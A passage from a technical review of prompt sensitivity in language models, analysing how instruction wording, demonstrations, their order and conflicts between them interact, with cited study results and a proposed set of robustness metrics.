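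One of the models, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a text. Much of this range may come from the order of the answer options rather than the wording. One of the six orders puts the correct answer first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with any order that never put the correct answer first. The averages are more informative. For another model, Mistral, the best and worst phrasings differed by 8 points when Habba and colleagues averaged over all the other prompt choices.

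They also compared ways of finding a good prompt from a limited sample of outputs. Picking the best value of each dimension separately did about as well as a linear regression on all the dimensions, and better than picking the best prompt in the sample. The agreement between the first two methods doesn't test whether the effects of the dimensions add up, because both methods assume that they do.

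Their advantage over the best observed prompt may be due to noise. The comparison used only zero-shot prompts, of which there are 3,276. If the sample had 100,000 outputs, each prompt would have about 30, and its measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 9 points. Much of the top prompt's score would then be due to luck. Each phrasing would have about 7,700 outputs and a standard error of 0.6 points. Averages this precise can be a better guide than the top prompt's score, even when there are substantial interactions. Because the prompts had no demonstrations, the result doesn't show how instructions and demonstrations combine.

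Another study, *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024), gives a reason to doubt additivity. The researchers varied the layout of the demonstrations and the query on 21 models, with up to 216 templates per dataset. For example, a label might appear as "sentiment: positive" or as "It was positive." They also changed the demonstrations, but not the wording of a task instruction. They could not rule out any part of a template as consistently bad, and some combinations of weak parts made strong templates, which would not happen if the effects of the parts were additive.

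Voronov and colleagues also checked whether the best templates stay the best when something else changes. They tested 30 templates and measured the overlap between the top ten in one setting and the top ten in another, calculated as the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.2. The overlap between different models was rarely above 0.5, and on a news dataset, adding demonstrations could change the ranking considerably. Some of this instability must come from near-ties, since the tenth-best template scored on average 90% as high as the best. Still, a template tuned with one set of demonstrations may not be a good choice with another.

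### Does the instruction matter less with more demonstrations?

The clearest interaction in DOVE involves the number of demonstrations. Habba and colleagues found that accuracy varied less across prompts with five demonstrations than across prompts with none, as the hidden-task account predicts. The reduction was minimal on some datasets, including Social IQa (questions about social situations) and the legal questions of MMLU-Pro. Even with demonstrations, scores on each dataset they plotted ranged over more than 20 points.

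Demonstrations don't protect against "prompt padding", which adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of a prompt. Romanou and colleagues found that padding particularly harmed few-shot prompts, lowering performance by up to 27%.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* points to another limit with an experiment on Qwen3-235B-A22B that resembles the worked-sums test by Tong and colleagues. In both studies, when every sum had the same wrong operator symbol, the output depended less on the symbol as examples were added. When each sum had a different wrong symbol, Qwen3's output depended more on the symbol as examples were added, whereas Tong and colleagues found only that the dependence persisted.

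Both experiments measured small changes in the model's output rather than its accuracy. A large gradient means the answer could easily change, not that it is wrong.

### Faults that compound

Shivagunde and colleagues' results include a test that crosses two changes to the prompt. Their full prompt had a task instruction, four demonstrations, and a short inline question after every input, including the query. One change replaced all the instructions, including the inline questions, with random words. The other removed the inline question from the four demonstrations but kept it after the query. Neither change altered the demonstrations' inputs or labels, and the main experiments never combined corrupted instructions with corrupted inputs or labels.

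The table gives average scores over ten datasets for five of the ten models. The last column applies the interaction formula.

| Model | Full prompt | Random words | No inline question in demonstrations | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | 40.7 | 40.4 | 13.3 | 0.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama-7B | 47.4 | 44.5 | 17.9 | 1.3 | −13.7 |
| OPT-30B-IML-MAX | 67.7 | 49.8 | 59.0 | 0.2 | −40.9 |
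| Llama-2-70B | 64.5 | 48.2 | 35.1 | 0.7 | −18.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 63.4 | 52.7 | 29.2 | 1.6 | −16.9 |

All ten models score lower when both parts change than adding the separate effects would predict. For Llama-2-70B, the additive prediction is 18.8 and the actual score is 0.7. Adding the effects in log-odds instead predicts about 22, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap.

A mismatch in layout explains the model's failure better than the loss of two sources of information about the task. Llama-2-70B could do without that information, since it scored 49.1 with four demonstrations and no instructions anywhere. With both changes, the query ends in a string of random words, while the demonstrations go straight from input to label, so nothing in the prompt shows that a label should come after the random words. When a single demonstration had random words in the same place, the score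 recovered from 0.7 to 37.7.

In the same study, the effects of two prompt components are nearly additive. Shivagunde and colleagues started from four demonstrations without instructions and added the task instruction, the inline questions, or both. The interactions for the ten models range from −5.7 to 2.2 points. With 100 queries from each dataset, the standard error of an interaction is around 3 points (less if one allows for the shared queries), so most of the interactions are hard to distinguish from zero.

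A third comparison from the study covers four models that weren't trained on instructions, and varies both whether the prompt has instructions and whether it has demonstrations. The interaction is positive, at about 9 to 12 points. Instructions added 6 to 13 points to prompts with demonstrations but almost nothing to prompts without them, where scores were below 5 either way. This is a floor effect: without demonstrations, these models hardly ever gave an answer that the scoring accepted, so removing the instructions couldn't lower their scores much.

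Romanou and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on questions from the knowledge test MMLU, using prompts without demonstrations. They applied pairs of perturbations to the questions, one after the other. Most pairs did more damage than either change alone, and some lowered accuracy by as much as 45%. Averaged over six benchmarks, the worst single word-level change lowered the model's accuracy by 8.5 points and the worst padding lowered it by 16.5. If those figures are roughly right for MMLU, the worst pairs did more damage than those two losses added together.

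The order of the two changes also made a difference, because the second edit acts on text that the first has already altered. For example, adding a typo to a word and then splitting the word in two can produce a different string from splitting it first and then adding the typo. Edits to the instruction and the demonstrations should not have this problem, because they change separate parts of the prompt.

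Two changes to a prompt can do more damage together than either does alone without interacting, because their separate effects add up. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) combined two kinds of added text, one "pathological" and the other relevant to the question. Performance losses were 66% larger with both than the average of the losses with each alone. The study correctly concludes that combining perturbations makes matters worse, but the effects partly overlap, since additive effects would make the joint loss twice the average, or 100% larger. For example, if one addition lowered performance by 6 points and the other by 4, the average loss would be 5 points, and a loss 66% larger would be 8.3 points, less than the sum of 10.

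### Faults that cancel

Perturbing the demonstrations can help if the query has the same fault. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, tested this with GPT-3.5-Turbo and two Llama 2 models on arithmetic word problems and on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They used four perturbations:

- **Typo.** Adjacent letters change places in about a tenth of the words.
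- **Synonym.** Each noun and verb has a 20% chance of giving way to a synonym, whether or not it suits the sentence.
- **Repetition.** A sentence from the problem appears twice.
- **Shortcut.** The problem includes the result of the first reasoning step.

The instruction, which told the model how to end its response, never changed. The first experiment altered only the query. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on the arithmetic problems, synonyms lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points, repetition by 5 to 6, and typos by 3 to 4.

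In the second experiment, every query was perturbed, and 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the prompt's eight demonstrations had the same kind of perturbation. Accuracy mostly rose with the number of perturbed demonstrations. Excluding typos, perturbing all eight demonstrations instead of none raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the arithmetic problems by an average of 3.5 points, with individual gains of 1.1 to 11.4 points. Typos in the demonstrations did not improve accuracy, and Zheng and Saparov suggest this may be because models have already seen so many in training. Shortcuts were also an exception to the upward trend for the larger Llama 2 model.

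This isn't quite enough to establish an interaction, because the second experiment had no clean queries. Perturbed demonstrations might have helped those too, in which case they would simply be better demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues' results on film reviews include all four conditions. For Llama-2-7B, the interaction is 88.7 − 56.9 − 48.0 + 100.0, or +83.8 points. Editing the demonstrations hurts with clean queries and helps with edited ones, so the interaction is a crossover, and no change of scale can remove it.

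In both studies the faults cancel because they match. Demonstrations with clumsy synonyms prepare the model for a query with clumsy synonyms. Changes to an instruction and its demonstrations can match in the same way, though neither study changed the instruction. Suppose the sample prompt's instruction asked for "good" or "bad" while the demonstrations kept the labels "positive" and "negative". The model would have to choose between two sets of answer words. Changing the demonstration labels to "good" and "bad" would remove the conflict, so the prompt with two changes could easily do better than the prompt with one. A typo in the instruction and a reworded review don't match in this way, so there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel.

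### Which demonstrations, and in what order

In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how much the effect of demonstrations depends on other factors. They tested four models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on seven classification datasets, varying which examples were in the prompt, the order of those examples, and how they divided and sampled the data. To study order, for instance, they fixed the other factors, tried ten orders and took the standard deviation of the scores. They repeated this for 20 settings of the other factors and averaged the standard deviations.

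On SST-2, the film-review dataset, changing the order of demonstrations for Flan-T5 gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points when the other factors stayed at a single random setting. That was more than the 2.2 points from varying everything at once, but the average over 20 settings was only 0.9. For Zephyr-7B, a single setting instead understated the effect of the choice of demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points compared with an average of 0.7. Testing one part of a prompt can therefore exaggerate or understate its effect, depending on how the rest of the prompt is fixed.

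Interactions can still affect Pecher and colleagues' averages, although they describe the averages as free of interactions. When a change helps in some settings and hurts in others, as in the second invented table, averaging the size of its effects gives a large number even if the main effect is close to zero. The method does stop the result from depending on one arbitrary setting.

Replacing the optimized prompt format with three minimal ones often made the order of the demonstrations matter much more, but had less effect on how much the choice of demonstrations mattered. The format made a big difference to Flan-T5 and little to Mistral and Zephyr. This experiment tests different demonstrations in different formats, but it compares whole formats, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any wording they contain.

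*Order Matters* (2025) extends the comparison of example choice and order to newer models but leaves out the instruction. It tested several orders of several demonstration sets. It measured order sensitivity as the average standard deviation across orders of the same set, and selection sensitivity as the average standard deviation across sets with the same numbered order. The two sensitivities were close for most of the 15 models. GPT-5 Nano had 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for selection, while Gemma-3 27B had 1.6 and 2.6.

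The second measure is harder to interpret than the first. The "third order" of one set puts different examples in different places from the third order of another, so comparing the two also picks up differences due to order. If order affects each set in its own way, with a spread of $\tau$, and the sets themselves differ in average quality by a spread of $\sigma$, then roughly

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \tau, \qquad \text{selection sensitivity} = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

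For Gemma-3 27B this gives $\sigma \approx 2.1$ points. For GPT-5 Nano it gives $\sigma \approx 0$, which would mean that no demonstration set was reliably better than another and the differences came entirely from the order. A tester who tries each set in only one order could then easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of content.

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things, as the table shows.

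| Experiment | Instruction | Demonstrations | Query | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | Four templates | Number, labels, template, task | Only its template | Many interactions with instruction quality, few with number or label balance |
| Habba and colleagues | 13 phrasings | None or five | Order, labels and separators of the options | Less variation with five |
| Voronov and colleagues | Not varied | Choice, number, layout | Layout | Best layout depends on the demonstrations |
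| Shivagunde and colleagues | Real or random words | Inline question present or absent | Inline question real or random | Compounding |
| Romanou and colleagues, paired changes | Not varied separately | None in the prompt | Pairs of surface changes | Mostly compounding |
| Zheng and Saparov | Not varied | Wording of 0 to 8 | Same kind of fault | Mostly cancelling |

None of these experiments tests all four versions of the sample prompt, which combine the original or paraphrased instruction with the original or reworded demonstrations. Weber and colleagues come closest because they reworded the text around both the query and the demonstrations, but their method would have left the reviews in our example unchanged.

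The experiments also differ in how they score answers, which may explain the sharpest disagreement among them. Weber and colleagues took the allowed label to which the model assigned the highest probability. Habba and colleagues matched each response to the option closest in meaning. Under either rule, a model that fails to follow the format is still assigned one of the allowed answers, which is sometimes correct. Shivagunde and colleagues let the model write freely and, on classification tasks, required an exact match with the correct label, so an answer in the wrong format scored zero.

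Compounding through format errors can therefore be severe under exact matching and almost invisible under the other two rules. On a balanced two-label task, guessing between the labels would score 50%, so the near-zero scores with doubly corrupted prompts must come mostly from responses that weren't valid labels. If Shivagunde and colleagues had restricted the output to the allowed labels, those scores would have been much higher and the interaction probably smaller. The exact-match result is more useful to someone whose software rejects malformed answers, while the restricted result better shows whether the model still understands the task.

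## Can good examples make up for a bad instruction, and which wins when they conflict?

Two correct demonstrations can make up for most of the damage from a garbled instruction. They help less when the instruction is clear but wrong, because they then contradict it. Which one prevails depends on how many demonstrations conflict with the instruction, where they appear in the prompt, and the content of the instruction.

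### When examples rescue an instruction

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct early test in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5, an older language model, on 1,462 tasks, each with a written definition as its instruction. They then damaged the definitions of 154 new tasks and tested each version alone and with two correct demonstrations. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, in percent, over the six categories of English tasks with exact-match scoring.

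| Definition | No demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39.8 | 52.6 |
| Stop words deleted | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| Words in random order | 12.2 | 49.1 |
| Definition of another task | Below 5 | 40.1 |

Scrambling the words lowers the score by 27.6 points without demonstrations and by 3.5 with them. If we treat removing the demonstrations as a second perturbation, the interaction is −24.1 points, meaning that the two perturbations together lower the score by 24.1 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Either part can therefore make up for the loss of the other, but losing both does far more damage. This is consistent with PromptRobust, which reports a smaller average drop for few-shot prompts, and DOVE, which reports a narrower spread of accuracy with five demonstrations.

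Gu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a random instruction with correct demonstrations "mostly outperforms" a correct instruction alone. In these six categories, the two score about the same (40.1% and 39.8%), and each scores higher in three. The demonstrations did much better on word analogies (38.2% against 19.7%), where the pattern is easy to see from two examples. The correct instruction did better on textual entailment (40.1% against 28.3%), where two examples leave much of the task unclear. On tasks in other languages, the demonstrations scored higher in only one of four categories.

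The last row of the table also differs from the others because its definition clearly describes a different task. With demonstrations present, this wrong definition lowers the score by 12.5 points, compared with 3.5 for a scrambled definition of the right task. Some of that gap arises because scrambled words still hint at the topic, but some probably arises because the model tries to follow the wrong definition. The 11-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly more with wrong definitions, from 59.2% to 43.9%, which may be because it is better at following instructions.

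To test instructions that people might really write, Gu and colleagues had three graduate students write new definitions for 23 of the tasks. With two demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy barely changed in most categories. Few-shot prompts can therefore be stable under rewording, but this experiment doesn't show that the demonstrations made them stable, because every run on these tasks included demonstrations, and the comparison set without them had different tasks and much shorter instructions.

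### Does the model also become steadier inside?

Qin and colleagues, who found that interactions between words can change even when the answer stays the same, built a measure of this change called interaction-based prompt sensitivity, or IPS. Let $e_S$ be the effect of a set of words $S$ on the log-odds of the correct answer under one template, and $e'_S$ its effect under another. After rescaling the effects, they keep only the sets with an effect above 0.1 under at least one template, and average

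$$\frac{|e_S - e'_S|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|e_S| + |e'_S|\right)}$$

over those sets, over pairs of templates and over questions. The ratio is 0 when the effect stays the same and 2 when it changes sign. In one of their examples, the question asks which animal does not lay eggs, and the template changes "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" goes from 0.624 to 0.608, a ratio of 0.03. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" goes from 0.518 to −0.059, a ratio of 2.

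Across 50 open-weight models, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, since a single effect would have to shrink by more than three quarters to reach it. Models with a lower IPS also tended to give more consistent answers.

When Qin and colleagues then added one, two or three demonstrations, IPS fell in every model they tested. For most models, the first demonstration brought a larger fall than the second or third. They infer that a single demonstration is enough to establish the task, after which the model relies less on superficial features of the template.

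The design doesn't fully support that inference. The zero-shot templates consist of the question, the options and headings such as "Answers:", while the few-shot templates also have an instruction to choose the single best answer and give only its letter. Going from zero to one demonstration therefore also adds an instruction, which might have produced part of the fall by itself. The later steps add only demonstrations, and their gains are smaller. Qin and colleagues also used the pair of templates that had been most sensitive with no demonstrations, and an extreme pair will often look less extreme in any new setting.

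The demonstrations changed format along with the query (in the "ANSWERS::" template, every demonstration also had "ANSWERS::"), so the experiment didn't test demonstrations in one format with a query in another. IPS was also lower with demonstrations in a further test on open-ended tasks, which used paraphrases and reordered instructions. In general, demonstrations mostly stabilized the effects of small sets of words. Effects that depend on more than two thirds of the words in the input stayed about as unstable as without demonstrations.

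### When examples add little or do harm

The evidence from final answers is less encouraging. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. They labelled the options with letters, ordinary numerals or Roman numerals, and instructed the model to respond with only the matching kind of label. They counted any response other than the exact label as wrong. For each model, they measured the gap in accuracy between its best and worst formats, with and without three demonstrations in the right format.

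The range narrowed in 12 of the 20 models and widened in 8, which is not far from what coin tosses would give. The average change was −4.3 points, but two Llama models with 70 billion parameters account for most of it. Without them the average is −1.1. (Lim and Lim ran those two on only about 600 questions each, but their ranges narrowed by 39 and 29 points, far more than sampling error could explain.)

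In one of the two, Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy with Roman numerals rose from 8% to 43%. The share of responses with valid labels rose from 11% to 83%, so the demonstrations mainly taught the model to answer in the required form. This matches what Long and colleagues found about format. A model that already uses the right labels has less to gain from demonstrations.

Lim and Lim conclude that demonstrations bring no significant gain in robustness. But their significance tests compare accuracy within each label format, not the range of accuracy across formats, so they don't directly measure robustness. On average, accuracy rose by about 3 points with letters and with Roman numerals, and fell by 0.2 points with ordinary numerals. None of these changes was significant.

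Although these averages are small, some individual effects are large and go in opposite directions. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three demonstrations raised accuracy with letters from 8% to 35% and lowered it with ordinary numerals from 39% to 26%, so numerals went from the better format to the worse one. Five of the 20 models were less accurate on average with demonstrations than without, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 4 to 8 points in every format. Demonstrations can therefore reduce the accuracy of a model that already follows instructions, even when every demonstration is correct and matches the format.

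For 17 of the models, Lim and Lim also removed the instruction from prompts without demonstrations, which widened the range by about 6 points. For the same models, adding three demonstrations to a prompt with an instruction narrowed the range by only about 1 point. The comparison is uneven because the instruction had already narrowed the range before the demonstrations were added, leaving less room for improvement. Still, the results suggest that demonstrations add little stability to a prompt that already specifies the form of the answer.

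Models can also learn more from demonstrations than the prompt writer intended. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes models that learned the answer format from one or three demonstrations, answered correctly in that format, and then wrote new questions. They had copied the whole pattern of the prompt, in which another question follows each answer.

A similar problem appears in Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They gave base models (those without post-training) a prompt with a list of rules for a helpful assistant and up to three sample exchanges. A GPT-4 judge scored the responses from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, leaving out the rules made no clear difference to the scores. Adding more sample exchanges raised the score on the first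 question and lowered it on the follow-up.

The sample exchanges all ended after one answer, which may be why the model did worse on follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three exchanges to two turns each, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.3 to 6.4.

They also tested mismatched answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.3 on first questions with no demonstrations and 7.8 with six good ones. When they moved each of the six answers to the next question, the score fell to 2.1. This drop is much larger than the small losses Min and colleagues found with random labels. Random labels still look like answers to the question, but a recipe in reply to a coding question shows a model that it should ignore the question. Good demonstrations may make up for a bad instruction, but bad ones can be much worse than none.

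Neither study shows how demonstrations affect models that reason at length before answering, because Lim and Lim asked for only the label and Zhao and colleagues tested base models.

### Why a contradictory prompt has no correct answer of its own

When the instruction and the demonstrations contradict each other, the prompt no longer has a single correct answer, so introducing the contradiction is not an intent-preserving perturbation. Suppose the instruction is to label each review by the writer's opinion of the acting, but the demonstrations are labeled by the writer's opinion of the whole film. For a review that praises the cast but pans the plot, the instruction supports "positive" and the demonstrations support "negative". Without a rule for which takes priority, neither answer is wrong.

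The prompt can supply a rule for resolving the conflict, such as "If an example disagrees with this instruction, ignore the example." The review then has one correct answer again. Training can also supply a rule. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models to treat a high-priority instruction as a function and a low-priority one as its input data. That work concerns conflicts between instructions, but one could apply the same rule to examples by declaring them data.

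Without a rule, the hidden-task account predicts that a model will follow whichever part supplies more evidence. Using the invented numbers from before, suppose the instruction adds 1 to the log-odds of its task and each contrary demonstration subtracts 0.5. With two such demonstrations, the two tasks are equally likely. With four, the probability of the instruction's task falls to 27%, and with eight to 5%. Such a model will switch from following the instruction to following the demonstrations as they accumulate.

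Camassa and Shiller (2026) found that models can switch from following the instruction to following the demonstrated pattern after repeated examples that contradict the instruction, according to Goworek and Dubossarsky's *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026). How easily a model switched was hard to predict from its scores on standard capability benchmarks. If this holds generally, a more capable model won't necessarily stick to the instruction.

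### Can one sentence overturn an instruction?

Goworek and Dubossarsky's own experiment uses a much smaller conflict. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, such as "letter" as "mouse". They then inserted a single sentence, without explaining why it was there, followed by a sentence to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". They recorded the probability of each of the two words as the next token. They tested all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words, with ten inserted sentences for each condition.

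On its own, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter", in this case) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word from 18% to 2%. The inserted sentence had almost no effect without the instruction, but the two interacted strongly, as the table shows for the mouse and the letter.

| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
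| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | The preferred word flips from "mouse" to "letter" |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | The preferred word flips from "letter" to "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" becomes less likely, but there is no flip |

Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model weighs the instruction against how the later sentence uses the word. In the second row, the sentence implies the opposite substitution, and in the third, it uses "mouse" in its ordinary sense, which counts against the instruction.

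Both flips have a simpler possible explanation. Each time, the winning word is the one in the inserted sentence. Perhaps the instruction makes both words plausible answers and the model then repeats whichever it saw last. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their results can't exclude this kind of repetition. It would have to depend on the instruction, since the sentence had so little effect by itself, but it wouldn't require the model to compare meanings.

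It's also unclear whether a flip counts as disobedience. The instruction is about how to *interpret* a word, but the test measures which word the model *produces*. Someone who agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" could reasonably keep saying "mouse".

The experiment varies both the wording of an instruction and the content that follows it, which few studies do. On 56 of the pairs, Goworek and Dubossarsky tried four other wordings and found broadly the same pattern, but the size of the effect varied a lot. In the contradictory case from the second row, the word in the inserted sentence gained about 50 points when the instruction began "For the rest of this conversation", and 21 to 29 points when it began "For the next sentence only". They describe the wordings as having the same intended meaning, but these two clearly differ in scope. Under the second, the instruction may well apply only to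 the inserted sentence and not to the query. The results are therefore good evidence that the wording and the later sentence interact, but weaker evidence about the effect of rewording an instruction without changing its intent. They also come from one model, and the inserted sentence shows a word in use rather than pairing an input with a label.

### When the examples disagree among themselves

Real sets of demonstrations often contain a mistake or two. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies what happens when exactly one demonstration follows a different rule from the rest. It uses two tasks. In one, the model has to work out from several examples which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for. In the other, it has to learn invented words for real things. Models score at chance on both tasks without demonstrations,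 so they can't answer from what they already know.

One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and by as much as 58 points in the worst case. The losses persisted even when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. When Qwen3-4B went from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer used the corrupted demonstration's operation 81% of the time, compared with 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

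A model that gave each demonstration equal weight should rarely do this. If each demonstration shifts the log-odds by 0.5, corrupting one of eight correct demonstrations lowers the log-odds of the right rule from 4 to 3, and its probability from 98% to 95%. The damage also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position, although all the demonstrations were equally informative. Both results suggest that the models give some positions far more weight than others.

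Jiao and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Middle layers carried traces of both rules, and a clear preference appeared only in late layers. They switched off a few attention heads that either attended heavily to a corrupted position or whose support for the right rule fell when a corruption appeared. This improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, or about 5 or 6 points for a model at 50%, but Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy. These heads are therefore part of the cause, but most of the damage must come from elsewhere.

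The demonstrations here conflict with each other, and no instruction names the correct operation. A follow-up experiment could add one that does, such as "The symbol means addition." If that removed most of the loss, the instruction would be making up for a bad demonstration, the reverse of what Gu and colleagues tested.

### What should a model do?

One view is that a model should follow the instruction when the examples conflict with it. An instruction is a deliberate statement of what someone wants, while examples have many features that nobody chose, such as their length, their tone and the fact that they stop after one turn. This also makes the model easier to predict and correct, since a user who wants something else can say so in a sentence.

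Suppose a teacher asks for the capital of each country and gives "Australia → Sydney", "Turkey → Istanbul" and "Brazil → Rio de Janeiro" as examples. The teacher very likely wants capitals and has made some common mistakes, so the helpful answer for Canada is Ottawa. A model that looks for a pattern might answer Toronto instead, because the examples are all famous cities.

The opposing view is that examples are often better evidence of what the user wants, because people can recognise the output they need even when they describe it badly. An office worker might ask for dates "in American format" but give four examples that all put the day first, such as "4 March → 04/03". The worker has probably got the name of the format wrong, and following the instruction would produce dates that the office would misread.

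Goworek and Dubossarsky give an example of how people handle this in conversation. Someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener understands that the speaker may no longer want tea, even though the speaker hasn't withdrawn the request.

The teacher knows the word "capital" but not the capitals, so the examples are more likely to be wrong than the instruction. The office worker knows the dates but not the word, so the error is more likely to be in the instruction. A model has to estimate which of the two is wrong, and that depends heavily on whether the examples could all be wrong for the same reason.

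Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that 5% of instructions misstate the task and 10% of demonstrations are wrong, and that a prompt has four demonstrations that all contradict the instruction in the same way. If errors in demonstrations are independent, four wrong ones together are very rare:

$$\frac{p(\text{instruction wrong})}{p(\text{demonstrations wrong})} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9^4}{0.95 \times 0.1^4} \approx 345.$$

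The model should follow the demonstrations. But if all four came from one old spreadsheet, they are right or wrong together, and the ratio becomes $(0.05 \times 0.9)/(0.95 \times 0.1) \approx 0.47$, so the instruction is about twice as likely to be right as the demonstrations. A model that abandons the instruction simply because more demonstrations contradict it is treating them as independent, but people often copy demonstrations from a single source.

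When the instruction and the demonstrations conflict, which one the model should follow can depend on who wrote them. If a company writes the instruction and its customers supply the demonstrations, following the demonstrations would let any customer change the task. The model should therefore follow the instruction, even if the demonstrations are a better guide to what that customer wants. When one person writes both parts for their own use, this concern doesn't apply, and the model should try to work out what the person meant.

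Often the best response would be to point out the conflict, but in *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that models almost never do this when two instructions disagree. Across 14 open-weight models, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned or hedged about the conflict, by their keyword count. When both instructions were in a single message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, however, the later sentence won. The advantage for the first of two commands evidently doesn't carry over to a command followed by a contrary use, so the instruction in a few-shot prompt may not benefit from usually coming first.

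*ConInstruct* (2025) tested a prompt that told models to acknowledge conflicting instructions and ask for clarification. The models did so, but they also began asking for clarification when there was no conflict.

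## What should a test of the whole prompt measure?

Before the first run, a tester should decide what to vary, how to score answers and what to report, and then publish those choices with the results so that they can be compared with those of other studies. A full test extends the four versions of the sample prompt to many instructions and many sets of demonstrations.

### Building the test

The tester should begin by listing the allowed changes, because a worst-case figure means little without that list. The example in this section uses 13 instructions (the original and 12 paraphrases), 20 sets of four labelled reviews as demonstrations, and all 24 orders of each set. The template stays fixed, and the 500 queries are reviews that appear in none of the demonstrations.

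Each change must also preserve the prompt's intent. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires all variants of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Under that rule, adding "Explain your answer" to the sample instruction creates a different prompt, not a variant.

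Automatic checks of meaning aren't enough, so people should also read a sample of the prompts with both the instruction and the examples changed. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced medical terms with the candidate synonyms whose word vectors were most similar. In one of the paper's examples, "auscultation" (listening to the body) became "stethoscope" (the instrument used to do it).

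Testers should also read the worst-scoring prompts. Annotators rejected 4 of the 100 PromptSuite paraphrases, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 10%. A few bad paraphrases hardly affect the average score, but they are likely to be among the worst-scoring prompts, because one that changes the task will probably score badly.

The tester then runs the same 500 queries through every combination of instruction and demonstration set, since reusing queries makes the comparisons more precise. As baselines, the tester also runs each instruction without demonstrations, to see whether the demonstrations help, and each demonstration set without an instruction, to see whether the instruction helps. Ajith, Pan and colleagues (2023) found in *InstructEval* that including an instruction in a few-shot prompt usually lowered accuracy slightly or left it no better in models with 1 to 20 billion parameters.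 If a model does just as well without the instruction, its stable accuracy when the instruction is paraphrased may only show that it makes little use of the instruction.

Finally, the tester should rerun some of the prompts unchanged. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models each marked 165 assignments five times with the same prompt. Gemini kept 99.4% of the assignments in the same grade band in all five runs, but GPT kept only 86.7%. A tester who ran two different prompts once each on GPT could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, may not remove the variation. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points at temperature zero.

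### The quantities to report

Let $p$ be one of $N$ complete prompts, each consisting of an instruction, a set of demonstrations and their order, and let $q$ be one of $n$ queries. The model's answer to $q$ under $p$ is $a_{pq}$, and $Y_{pq}$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of prompt $p$ is $A_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_q Y_{pq}$.

| Quantity | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
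| Mean accuracy | $\bar{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_p$ | How well the model does with a typical prompt |
| Spread | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_p (A_p - \bar{A})^2}$ | How much accuracy depends on the prompt |
| Worst-case accuracy | $\min_p A_p$ | How badly an allowed prompt can do |
| Performance drop rate | $1 - A_p / A_{\text{clean}}$ | What share of the clean accuracy a change destroys |
| Flip rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_q \mathbb{1}[a_{pq} \neq a_{p'q}]$ | How many answers differ between two prompts |
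| Chance-corrected agreement | $\kappa = \dfrac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$ | Whether different prompts fail on the same queries |
| Interaction | $A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{instruction}} - A_{\text{demonstrations}} + A_{\text{clean}}$ | Whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones |
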